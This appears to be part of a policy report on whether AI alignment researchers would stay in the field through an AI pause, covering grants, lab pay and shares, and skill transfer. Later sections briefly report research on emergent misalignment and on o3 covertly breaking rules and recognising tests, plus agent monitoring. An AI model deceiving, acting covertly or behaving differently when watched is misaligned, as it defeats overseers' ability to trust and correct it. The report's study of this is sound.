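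Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, reported that a fifth of the Russian scientists they surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state, such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, 12% of scientists who had received a Western grant would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those who had not. A conference paper by Ball and Gerber, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reported that grants from Russian foundations made no difference.

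The respondents were 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. The abstract of the 2005 article misleadingly describes them as experts in weapons of mass destruction. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, and Gerber and Ball (2008) state in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* that the sample did not include scientists from the military-industrial complex. They report that the fieldwork ran from November 2002 to January 2003. This was a decade after the worst of the crisis, so the people most likely to emigrate or change career had presumably already done so.

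There are two reasons to doubt that the grants caused the whole difference between 12% and 25%. First, the survey recorded only what scientists said they would do, and a scientist who depends on Western money, or hopes for more of it, has a reason not to tell an American-funded survey that he would work in North Korea. Second, those who won grants may have been better scientists with more friends in the West, and so less tempted to work in Iran in the first place. Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Unsuccessful applicants would be a fairer comparison than people who never applied, but there were only about 72 of them, and the 25% figure combines the two groups.

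Scientists also acted very differently from how they said they might. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. According to a 1996 estimate quoted in *International scientific migrations*, ten researchers left science for other work inside Russia for every one who went abroad. Retention programmes aimed mainly at stopping emigration therefore addressed the smaller loss, though for weapons scientists it was the more dangerous one.

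A more recent programme, the European Union's Career Integration Grants, tried to settle experienced researchers in rich countries. It funded those moving to a post in a member or associated country. *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026), a blog post, summarises a study in which Marco Seeber and colleagues traced the careers of applicants from 2011 to 2013. Grant winners had an 8.2% higher chance of settling in the host country long term than unsuccessful applicants. The difference was concentrated among people without tenure, people moving to lower-ranked institutions and others with little else to fall back on. The blogger points out that a committee chose the winners, so some might have settled anyway.

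### What it would cost to keep alignment researchers

Small grants can keep scientists in their field when their alternatives are poor. Scientists outside Moscow responded more than those in it, and in Seeber's study untenured applicants responded more than tenured ones. The NIH study fits this pattern less well because it shows what happens when funding stops. The trainees who left were young, mobile and poorly protected, so their alternatives may not have been worse than other people's. They needed the grant more because they had no other way to stay in their labs.

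Alignment researchers have the weak job security of a postdoc but much better alternatives than a Soviet physicist had, which makes them more expensive to fund. Six hundred of Soros's grants cost $300,000. If a donor offered a year's salary to 600 alignment researchers, about the number of technical staff in the 2025 count, it would cost $120 million at $200,000 each, the illustrative nonprofit salary used earlier. At $500,000 each, the illustrative salary at a frontier lab, it would cost $300 million.

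The cost for each person who stays because of the money depends on how many would have stayed without it. The table uses two guesses for how many more people stay per 100 grant recipients: 40, which is roughly Ganguli's estimate, and eight, which treats the European result as eight percentage points. The European result measures staying in a country rather than a field, so it is only a rough guide to how people with reasonable alternatives behave.

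| Grant per person | Total for 600 people | Cost per extra person kept, if 40 in 100 stay because of it | The same, if 8 in 100 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $300,000 | $1,250 | $6,250 |
| $200,000 | $120 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| $500,000 | $300 million | $1.25 million | $6.25 million |

Under the pessimistic guess, $120 million would keep 48 people who would otherwise have left, and under the optimistic one, 240. Even 240 may be an underestimate, because some researchers at a nonprofit that has lost all its money will have no safety job unless somebody funds one. For them, replacement funding is more like a late R01 grant from the NIH than like a bonus, and it might keep nearly all of them if it arrived quickly enough.

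Soviet scientists usually kept their posts, however badly paid, so a year's salary of $500 came on top of whatever their institutes managed to pay. For a laid-off alignment researcher, a year's salary of $200,000 would replace lost pay. The hypothetical researcher from the beginning of this report already had an offer of that size from a nonprofit and still needed just over $100,000 more to turn down a software job. Giving 600 people like him $300,000 each would cost $180 million a year.

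These totals cover only salaries. Experiments also need computing power, and evaluators need access to models. The payments would have to continue for as long as the pause did. Soros could make a single payment and hope that the Russian economy recovered, whereas salaries of $120 million a year would total $600 million over a five-year pause.

Still, these sums are small by the AI industry's standards. $120 million is about 0.15% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. Each alignment researcher is expensive to keep, but there are so few that a single rich company or donor could afford to keep the whole field. During a pause, though, that company or donor might no longer be rich enough or willing to do so.

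### Who would pay

Salaries for the technical staff in the 2025 count would cost about $148 million a year, assuming $500,000 for each lab employee and $200,000 for everyone else. If the field has kept growing at 21% a year, the annual cost would be about $180 million by late 2026.

Philanthropists pay for most of the work at nonprofits. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Early in 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype, is another major donor, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of the startups, including Goodfire, have investors instead of donors.

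Governments contribute less, and much of what they spend goes to testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the main exception to the general lack of public money. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research by outside groups. Its partners included Anthropic, so even this fund was not wholly independent of the AI industry.

The philanthropic money is closely tied to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz's older fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which also trains frontier models. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, nearly all of which is presumably in the company's shares. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025 and promised $25 billion for health research and making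 society more resilient to AI. Not all of this money will go to alignment, but a large part of what might replace lost funding is in shares whose price depends on the future of AI.

How far a fall in those shares would reduce giving is simple to work out if a donor gives a fixed proportion of their wealth each year:

fall in giving = share of wealth in AI companies × fall in their value

A hypothetical foundation has $1 billion, 60% of it in AI shares, and gives away 10% of its wealth each year. If the shares lose half their value, its wealth falls to $700 million and its annual giving falls from $100 million to $70 million, a drop of 30%. A founder whose whole fortune is in one lab would have to cut giving by 50%. Donors can soften the cut by drawing on savings, and grants already paid out are safe. But donors may cut more than this calculation implies if most of their shares are hard to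 sell. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed the risk of the field's sudden dependence on one fortune.

Soros had made his money in currency markets, and the collapse of Soviet science did not reduce it. By contrast, a pause that displaced AI researchers could also impoverish the people best placed to help them.

How much a pause would cost donors who hold shares in AI labs depends on the kind of pause. If a single lab stopped, its shares might fall while its rivals' rose, and a donor with shares in several labs would lose little. A national pause of a year or more would threaten every frontier lab in the country at once. A coordinated slowdown would probably do less damage, since the labs could keep selling their existing models without losing customers to one another.

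Lower valuations would help in one way, by reducing A, the value of a researcher's best alternative. The companies that lost value would probably offer new recruits less, and equity pay at the remaining labs would be worth less too. Suppose the invented researcher's $550,000 software offer fell by 20%, to $440,000. After the $50,000 cost of moving, it would be worth $390,000 to him, less than the $400,000 at which he values the nonprofit job, so he would stay without extra pay. This works only if the nonprofit can still afford the job and if banks and other employers outside AI do not make up the difference.

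A donor with a lot of AI stock would be practical to sell some before a pause and hold the cash. About $66 million would pay all 332 people at nonprofits and startups in the 2025 count $200,000 each for a year. If the donor agreed terms with the nonprofits in advance, the money could reach them within days of a funding cut, well before the 30-day point when American labs began to lose people.

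## Whether industry pay would draw alignment researchers away

Frontier labs pay several times what safety nonprofits, universities and government institutes can offer. Much of that pay is in shares, so a pause could narrow the gap by lowering share prices, but even a very large fall would not close it. However, some alignment researchers seem willing to give up a lot of money to do the work, and others have already earned enough that they no longer need a salary.

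### What comparable people earn

The best figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's stock-market filings. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the company spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month, which is about $1.28 million a year. This figure averages all employees, from researchers to office staff. It is also an accounting cost, which can differ a good deal from what an employee's shares would sell for today.

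OpenAI's British company provides a clearer split between salary and shares. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) reports that it had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* puts salaries at £87 million and shares at £168 million, or about £790,000 in salary and £1.53 million in shares per person. The average cost per person had been £1.1 million a year earlier. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's report, points out that the average hides large differences, since researchers earn the most and the London office also has sales, marketing and government-affairs staff.

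Neither average separates safety teams from other staff. Job adverts suggest that the labs pay alignment researchers about the same salaries as their other researchers. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI advertised alignment and safety research posts at roughly $300,000 to $500,000 a year, excluding shares. In December of that year OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions that Anthropic often advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000.

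Pay is much lower outside the labs. Apollo Research advertised technical posts in London at about £100,000 to £180,000 in 2025. METR, which recruits in the San Francisco Bay Area, has offered considerably more. Britain's AI Security Institute offered about £65,000 to £145,000.

| Post | Salary | Shares | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average cost of all staff, late 2026 | – | – | $1.28 million |
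| OpenAI in Britain, average of all staff, 2025 | $1.04 million | $2.02 million | $3.06 million |
| Alignment or safety researcher at a frontier lab, 2025 adverts | about $300,000–500,000 | extra | – |
| Apollo Research, technical staff, 2025 adverts | about $130,000–240,000 | – | – |
| AI Security Institute, technical staff, 2025 adverts | about $85,000–190,000 | none | about $85,000–190,000 |
| New American postdoc on the NIH scale, 2025 | about $62,000 | none | about $62,000 |

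(The pound is converted at $1.32.)

A nonprofit researcher on the illustrative $200,000 would earn about six times as much at Anthropic's average pay. The best-paid technical staff at the AI Security Institute would earn about sixteen times as much at the average pay for OpenAI's office in the same city. Counting salary alone, the nonprofit researcher would earn a little over twice as much, at a lab salary of $450,000, and the institute's staff about five and a half times as much.

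A new American biologist in 2025 faced a smaller pay gap. An industry job might pay about twice as much as a postdoc, but the NIH study found that most people displaced by late grants did not get industry jobs. The hypothetical Moscow physicist of 1993 could earn nearly four times her salary by moving to the trading company. A foreign university would have paid her fifty times her salary, but few of her colleagues had an offer from one.

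The alignment researcher's ratio therefore falls between those of the postdoc and the very best Soviet scientists. But these ratios measure how tempting an alternative is, not how badly someone needs it. IT之家 gives the average rent of a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco as $4,400 a month, about a quarter of a $200,000 salary before tax. A nonprofit researcher can live on the rest, whereas a physicist earning $600 a year might have had to leave science to afford food.

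### What a safety employer has to match

High pay elsewhere raises the pay a safety employer must offer. The size of the increase depends on the rival employer, because V, the non-pay value of safety work, offsets a rival's higher pay only if the rival's job lacks that value.

The invented alignment researcher would turn down the $550,000 software job if a nonprofit paid him just over $300,000. Suppose his other offer is instead from Anthropic's alignment team, at the company's average of $1.28 million. He would be doing safety work there too, so V appears on both sides and cancels out. After subtracting his $50,000 cost of moving, the nonprofit would have to pay $1.23 million, unless he also values being independent of the labs.

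Paying about $1.23 million a year to each of the 332 people at nonprofits and startups in the 2025 count would cost about $408 million a year, compared with $66 million at $200,000 each. Donors would need far less than $408 million, because most of these people would not have an offer from a lab. If one in five did, and the nonprofits matched only those offers, the extra cost would be about $68 million a year. That would still roughly double the salary bill, and the other four in five would probably object to the pay gap.

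A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a lab's safety team stays in the field, but the field loses some of its independence. Karpf doubts that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would remain outsiders for long, because an evaluator with the same skills as Anthropic's staff, a desk in the same office and a fifth of the pay will "eventually apply for a job at Anthropic". Karpf thinks paying evaluators competitively would probably mean taking money from funders who are heavily invested in the company.

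Karpf gives no examples of evaluators who have done this. His figure of a fifth is a supposition, though it's close to the ratio between $200,000 and Anthropic's average. But the incentive is real, and it would matter even if few evaluators moved, because someone who hopes to work at a lab next year has a reason not to annoy it now. If the labs expanded their safety teams during a slowdown, such jobs would be easier to get.

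### When the shares fall

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 when it went public. Suppose a newly hired alignment researcher there earns $450,000 in salary and receives 10,000 shares a year. At $83 the shares are worth $830,000, and her total pay is $1.28 million, the same as the company's average. The table shows what happens if the share price falls and the company doesn't make up the loss.

| Share price | Fall | Her pay for the year | How much more than a $200,000 nonprofit job |
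|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | none | $1,280,000 | $1,080,000 |
| $41.50 | 50% | $865,000 | $665,000 |
| $24.90 | 70% | $699,000 | $499,000 |
| $0 | 100% | $450,000 | $250,000 |

If the share price halves, her pay falls by about a third. Even if the shares become worthless, her salary alone would still be more than twice what the nonprofit pays. So a fall in share prices would make it easier for nonprofits to hire, but would not make their pay competitive.

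A fall in the value of lab equity during a pause would also make it harder for a lab to keep its own safety team. Suppose a trading firm offers the same researcher $900,000 a year in cash, and she would accept $200,000 less to do safety work. Ignoring the cost of moving, she stays at the lab as long as it pays her more than $700,000. She would stay after a 50% fall and leave after a 70% fall. Equity pay therefore makes it harder for labs to hire researchers away from nonprofits during a pause, but it also makes labs more likely to lose safety researchers to banks and other employers whose pay does not depend on AI.

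A company can soften the effect of a falling share price on pay by granting more shares. If Anthropic's share price fell 50%, it would have to give a researcher 20,000 shares a year instead of 10,000 to restore her pay, which would dilute its other shareholders' holdings. It could offer new recruits the same deal, and a researcher at a nonprofit would then find the lab's offer as tempting as before.

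People who joined early are in a different position because they hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), staff can buy at an average price of $2.91. Someone with 100,000 options at that price could make about $8 million before tax at $83 a share, and about $3.9 million if the share price halved to $41.50.

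It is hard to say how far a long pause would push the price down. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If so, a pause by Anthropic alone that stopped this work would presumably cost shareholders a lot.

The share price could fall a long way for other reasons. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor quoted by Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, thinks Anthropic's valuation assumes that it "wins at absolutely everything". The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, which most people regarded as a triumph, and closed at $97.17. A holder of 10,000 shares lost $143,300 on paper that day.

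### What leaving costs

Lab employees' shares usually vest over several years, and employees forfeit any unvested shares when they leave. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.03 billion stock units for which they had not yet completed the required service. At $83 each, these were worth about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million per employee, although nobody outside the company knows how the units are distributed.

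A researcher with $3 million of shares vesting evenly over three years would lose $1 million a year by resigning today. A rival lab might compensate her, as companies competing for staff often do, but a nonprofit could not. If the share price halved, so would her loss. A researcher whom the lab dismisses normally loses her unvested shares anyway, so they give her no reason to turn down work elsewhere.

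In December 2025 OpenAI ended its rule that new staff had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, so a recruit who leaves in the first few months now forfeits fewer shares.

In 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing even shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety-minded researcher who had resigned that April, refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports, and he kept his shares. He went on to found the AI Futures Project. His choice is unusually good evidence that at least one person in the field would give up most of their wealth on principle, though he risked it for the freedom to speak rather than for a job.

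A lock-up, by contrast, restricts when staff can sell their shares but leaves them free to work elsewhere. According to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026), Anthropic's current and former staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell a further 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists further dates on which restricted shares might be released, at 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, or from mid-December to early February. Staff can resign before then and keep their vested shares, but if a pause begins before they can sell, they bear the fall in price.

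The law on changing jobs depends on where the lab is. California, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce non-compete terms, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. Most staff there can also resign with little or no notice. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore move to another lab within weeks.

British courts enforce non-compete terms they consider reasonable, and notice periods of one to three months are common. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some of its London researchers from joining competitors for six months or a year while continuing to pay them. A one-year term could stop someone from moving to a rival lab for the whole of a one-year pause. Depending on its wording, it might still let them join a university or the AI Security Institute, since neither sells AI models. Terms meant to protect trade secrets could therefore lead a few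 people to take up publicly funded AI safety work.

### People who no longer need a salary

Past displaced scientists rarely had savings worth mentioning. Some alignment researchers now have enough money to work for nothing, pay others or retire.

At the offer price, the share awards held by Anthropic's staff were worth an average of about $44 million per employee before tax and the cost of exercising options. Early employees hold far more than recent recruits, so the average is a poor estimate of a typical holding. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. Fore cites another estimate that at least 400 people hold $100 million or more. Both estimates come from outsiders' models, because the company has published only totals.

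Even $10 million would be enough to change a researcher's choices. If tax took half and she spent 4% of the remainder each year, she would have $200,000 a year to live on, the same as the nonprofit salary used in these examples. She could work unpaid at a nonprofit, or continue her research independently if she could get access to models and computing power.

If the estimate of 2,800 is right, about half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would be in this position. If its alignment researchers are typical, about 20 of the 40 in the 2025 count would be too. The true number is probably higher, because all 40 had joined by September 2025, before many of their colleagues. The group is small, but it presumably includes many of the most experienced people in the field.

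Wealth also tends to raise V, because money matters less to people as they get richer. A researcher with student debts might give up $50,000 a year for work she believes in, but if she had $5 million in the bank, she might give up $500,000 a year with little noticeable change in how she lives.

The same wealth makes it easier to stop working. Someone tired after years at a frontier lab might see a long pause as a good moment to leave, particularly if she thinks the immediate danger has passed. On the day Anthropic went public, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many staff would now leave. It is much too soon to know, because most have been able to sell only a small part of their shares. Very high pay doesn't keep everyone. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, despite having been recruited with a package reportedly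 worth more than $1 billion.

Anthropic employees have so far talked mostly about using their wealth to buy houses and furniture and help relatives, according to a New York Times report summarised by Kanchwala (2026) in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*. Some are considering donations worth millions, which could support colleagues at nonprofits as long as the company's shares hold their value.

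Lab shares are very unevenly spread among researchers. Most people at nonprofits, universities and government institutes have none, and someone who joined a lab in 2026 may have hardly any vested shares. During a pause, these researchers would depend on a salary much as anyone else does.

### How much pay researchers will give up

Economists have tried to measure how much pay scientists will give up for work they like. The best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so a simple comparison of jobs can make it look as if scientists give up no pay for freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person. If a biologist is offered $80,000 by a company that keeps its research secret and $60,000 by one that lets her publish, the difference can't be due to her ability.

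Stern studied postdoctoral biologists and found that companies that let scientists publish offered them roughly a quarter less. If the hypothetical alignment researcher with a $550,000 software offer would accept the same discount, they would need about $412,000 to choose safety work. The nonprofit's $200,000 salary is 64% below the software offer. If alignment researchers valued their work only as much as Stern's biologists valued publishing, most of those with such a software offer would take it.

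Alignment researchers would probably accept a larger pay cut than biologists to keep doing their work, since someone who thinks AI could kill everyone presumably cares more about preventing this than a biologist cares about publishing. But an average can hide large differences between individuals. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked American science and engineering PhD students how much extra pay they would want for giving up publishing in an industry job, and the answers varied widely. Alignment researchers surely vary too, and a pause would first drive out those who value the work least.

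The most relevant evidence about alignment researchers comes from MATS, a programme that trains newcomers by having them do research with experienced mentors. In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had taken part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. Only one was working on capabilities, though two others working on capabilities replied too late to be included in the main results.

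These results suggest that few trainees had moved to capabilities work, but they could greatly overstate how many stayed in alignment. The 72 respondents were only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni. The true share still in alignment would be 36% if every alumnus who did not reply had left, and 90% if they had all stayed. People who have left a field are less likely to fill in a survey from a programme that tried to get them into it, so the true share is probably somewhat below the 78% found among respondents.

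A second survey, in late 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The results are also hard to interpret. Of the 106 respondents in its table of recent cohorts, about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab, so most must have been counted in both groups. Elsewhere in the same analysis, the share at safety organisations is 50 to 80% or more. The survey supports the impression that most respondents stayed in the field, but not any precise figure.

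In a recruitment notice for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. It had trained 446 people by then. MATS does not explain in the notice how it arrived at the 80% figure, and a programme seeking applicants has an incentive to present its record favourably.

MATS participants seem to care about more than money. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have joined without a stipend, when MATS paid $4,800 a month. The 2026 programme offered $15,000 for twelve weeks, a rate of $65,000 a year, plus housing and meals. But forgoing a stipend for one summer is much easier than accepting a low salary through a pause of several years, especially when the summer may lead to a job at a lab. One alumnus about to join Anthropic's alignment researchers mentioned savings and useful work among the benefits. Another, after years of applying for safety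 posts, had found living on short-term grants too stressful.

The surveys have a more basic weakness as evidence about pay. MATS rightly counted safety jobs at frontier labs as alignment work, but these are also among the best-paid jobs a young researcher can get. Someone who goes from MATS to Anthropic's alignment team can act on her convictions and be paid well, so her career doesn't show whether she would stay in the field if it paid only $200,000.

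Higher industry pay is the best reason to distrust optimism based on the field's past loyalty. Most technical staff in the 2025 count worked outside the frontier labs, usually for much less than a lab would pay, which partly answers this concern. Some had turned down lab jobs, showing that they would give up a great deal of money. Others had never been offered one or had applied and been rejected, so their low pay is little evidence of how they would respond to a better job. The MATS surveys do not distinguish between these groups because they do not report which offers people declined.

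The proportion of safety researchers who have never had to choose between safety work and higher pay has probably grown since then, because Anthropic has moved many of its model-builders into safety work. Early lab employees have the largest salaries to lose, but they also have shares that would let them live without a salary. Recent recruits have neither much wealth nor a record of accepting low pay for safety work. If a lab cut its safety team during a pause, these recruits would probably be the hardest for a nonprofit to keep in the field.

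## Whether alignment skills can be used, and kept up, outside frontier labs

An alignment researcher can take a better-paid job elsewhere only if another employer wants their skills. In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which raise a worker's output at many firms, from specific skills, which raise it at only one. Specific skills lose most of their value when the worker loses the job.

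Suppose an engineer's work is worth $400,000 a year to her lab, $320,000 of it for her ability to train neural networks and $80,000 for her knowledge of the lab's own code. Another employer would pay only for her ability to train networks, so displacement would cost her 20% until she learned the new employer's code. If the proportions were reversed, she would lose 80%. Such losses can last a long time. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms were still earning about 25% less than expected years later.

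Skills can also be tied to a field. Derek Neal found in *Industry-Specific Human Capital* (1995) that displaced workers who changed industry lost more in wages than those who found work in the same one. An alignment researcher who knows how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities could use that knowledge at several safety employers, but at few others. Soviet weapons physicists and the engineers laid off after the Apollo programme had skills that few employers other than governments would pay for.

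### Who else would buy the skills

Alignment work combines several kinds of skill, and many researchers have more than one. The entries in this table are judgements based on what the work involves, because little data exists on the careers of people who have left the field.

| Part of the work | Other buyers | What someone leaving safety work would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Running training experiments | Capabilities teams, AI startups, trading firms, companies adapting models to their own data | Knowledge of the lab's code, and practice at the largest scale |
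| Evaluation: testing what models can do and tend to do | Companies that buy or sell AI products, cybersecurity firms, consultancies | Practice in testing for deception and sabotage |
| Interpretability: studying models' inner workings | A few startups, and AI companies that need to find faults in their models | Most of the specialised methods |
| Theory | Universities, trading firms | Nearly all of the subject matter |
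| Policy | Governments, think tanks, law firms, companies' policy teams | Contacts and inside knowledge, which go out of date quickly |

Running training experiments is probably the alignment skill that transfers best to work outside frontier labs. The code that trains a model to be honest is much like the code that trains it to answer insurance questions, and an engineer who can work out why a training run failed is useful in both jobs.

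Evaluators would also find work, but of a different kind. A bank that plans to use a chatbot needs someone to check that it gives customers the right answers. The bank has less use for a test of whether the chatbot behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching. A researcher who spends three years there will get little practice designing such tests.

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's weights. Many companies rent their AI from a lab and never see the weights, so a researcher who joined such a company could not use their interpretability skills there. The company would be hiring them for their general mathematics and programming skills.

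Theorists have the weakest job market for their specialism, but they can most easily continue their work unpaid because it needs hardly any equipment. A theorist could write trading software during the week and work on proofs at the weekend. Policy staff might find more work during a pause than before it, because governments would need people who understand the labs to write rules and check compliance.

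### Where AI workers have moved

Data on AI workers in general suggest that they have many possible employers, though technology companies have drawn an unusually large share of these workers. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced AI workers' moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They counted someone as an AI worker if the title or description of the job that person was leaving contained any of 213 terms, which covered robotics and hardware as well as machine learning.

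The researchers compared where AI workers and other workers went when they left their employers. For example, if 30% of the other workers who left American manufacturers went to technology companies, the researchers would expect 30% of the AI workers who left to do the same. In 2022, more AI workers than expected moved into American technology companies from every sector.

Li and colleagues also ranked companies by how central they were to these moves, giving more weight to those that hired from other central companies. Seven of the top ten in the United States were technology companies, and the other three were JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. In Europe, only one of the top ten was a technology company, and the list included Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen. A displaced researcher in Europe might therefore depend less on the technology industry for a job, but jobs in other industries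 may not resemble alignment research.

AI hiring has become more concentrated. Across the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, the top tenth of hiring companies hired 55.8% of the AI workers who changed employer in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The figure for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring. But if the largest AI employers all cut back in a pause, they would remove a larger share of the market now than in 2010.

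These figures have serious limits as a guide to alignment researchers. They leave out universities, nonprofits and unlisted companies, which in those years included OpenAI and Anthropic. Li and colleagues classified people by the job they left, so a machine-learning engineer who became a sales manager at Walmart would count as an AI worker moving there. Most of the moves also took place in a growing market, and many were presumably voluntary.

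Alignment researchers are also far too few to affect such totals. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), another study of moves between American firms, also used keyword searches and identified about 1.2 million AI workers between 2010 and 2023. The roughly 600 technical staff in the 2025 safety count would be about one in 2,000 of them.

More recent data cover people whose work is closer to alignment research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the British company Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, up to August 2026. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

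Three rival frontier labs took 60% of the leavers, and all three might want fewer people in a coordinated slowdown. The figures do not show that frontier labs were the leavers' only option. Some of the best-known left to start companies, and those who joined rivals may also have had offers from banks or universities. The figures also do not separate alignment researchers from everyone else.

Returning to research may be harder than leaving it. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, reports that those who move from universities to industry publish less and patent more. Safety nonprofits and universities usually judge applicants by their published work, so someone who spends a long pause on private projects may be just as skilled as before but have far fewer recent publications. Even lab researchers can be short of recent publications. According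 to Nolan, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers.

### What researchers can do without a lab

Alignment researchers outside frontier labs need someone to pay for their skills, but even those who find a willing nonprofit may lack a suitable model to study. How much this matters depends on the research.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, look at its internal activity and train it further. Research on emergent misalignment shows how much outsiders can do. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used a service that OpenAI sells to the public. They also found a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight model from Alibaba, and within months other researchers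 had produced it in open models with only half a billion parameters.

OpenAI's researchers then found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o, including one they associated with a "toxic persona", that helped control the behaviour. Outside researchers found something comparable in an open-weight model, but without GPT-4o's weights they could not check whether their explanation also held for GPT-4o. Researchers can use open models to discover a problem and suggest a cause, but someone with access to the frontier model still has to confirm that the cause is the same there.

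Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that safety research usually needs much less computing power than frontier training. An open model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes and run on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a typical rental price in 2025, running it continuously for a month would cost roughly $29,000. A small nonprofit could afford that for some projects, though a full year would cost more than a $200,000 salary. Repeatedly training a model of that size would cost far more.

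Some alignment work requires a lab's cooperation but not a job there. In 2025 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's model o3 for covert rule-breaking before and after OpenAI trained it to behave better, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Apollo's staff could also read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary customers. They found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which they could not have learned from its answers alone.

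Outsiders given deeper access have so far faced limits on what they may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team saw internal data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but other researchers cannot check or build on the removed evidence.

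METR depends on the labs for model access as well as information. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but that the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In a pause, a donor could replace METR's income but could not give it access to another organization's model.

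Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the labs, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. These evaluators would have more access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. If other labs did the same, a displaced researcher at a nonprofit could do some of the work that now requires a job at a lab.

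That would still leave out two kinds of work. One is changing how a frontier model is trained and observing the effects, which needs the lab's training methods and a lot of its computing power. The other is running the safeguards on models in use. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system examined over a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Outside researchers can propose a better monitor, but they cannot easily test it on that many real decisions.

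### Paused training and closed labs

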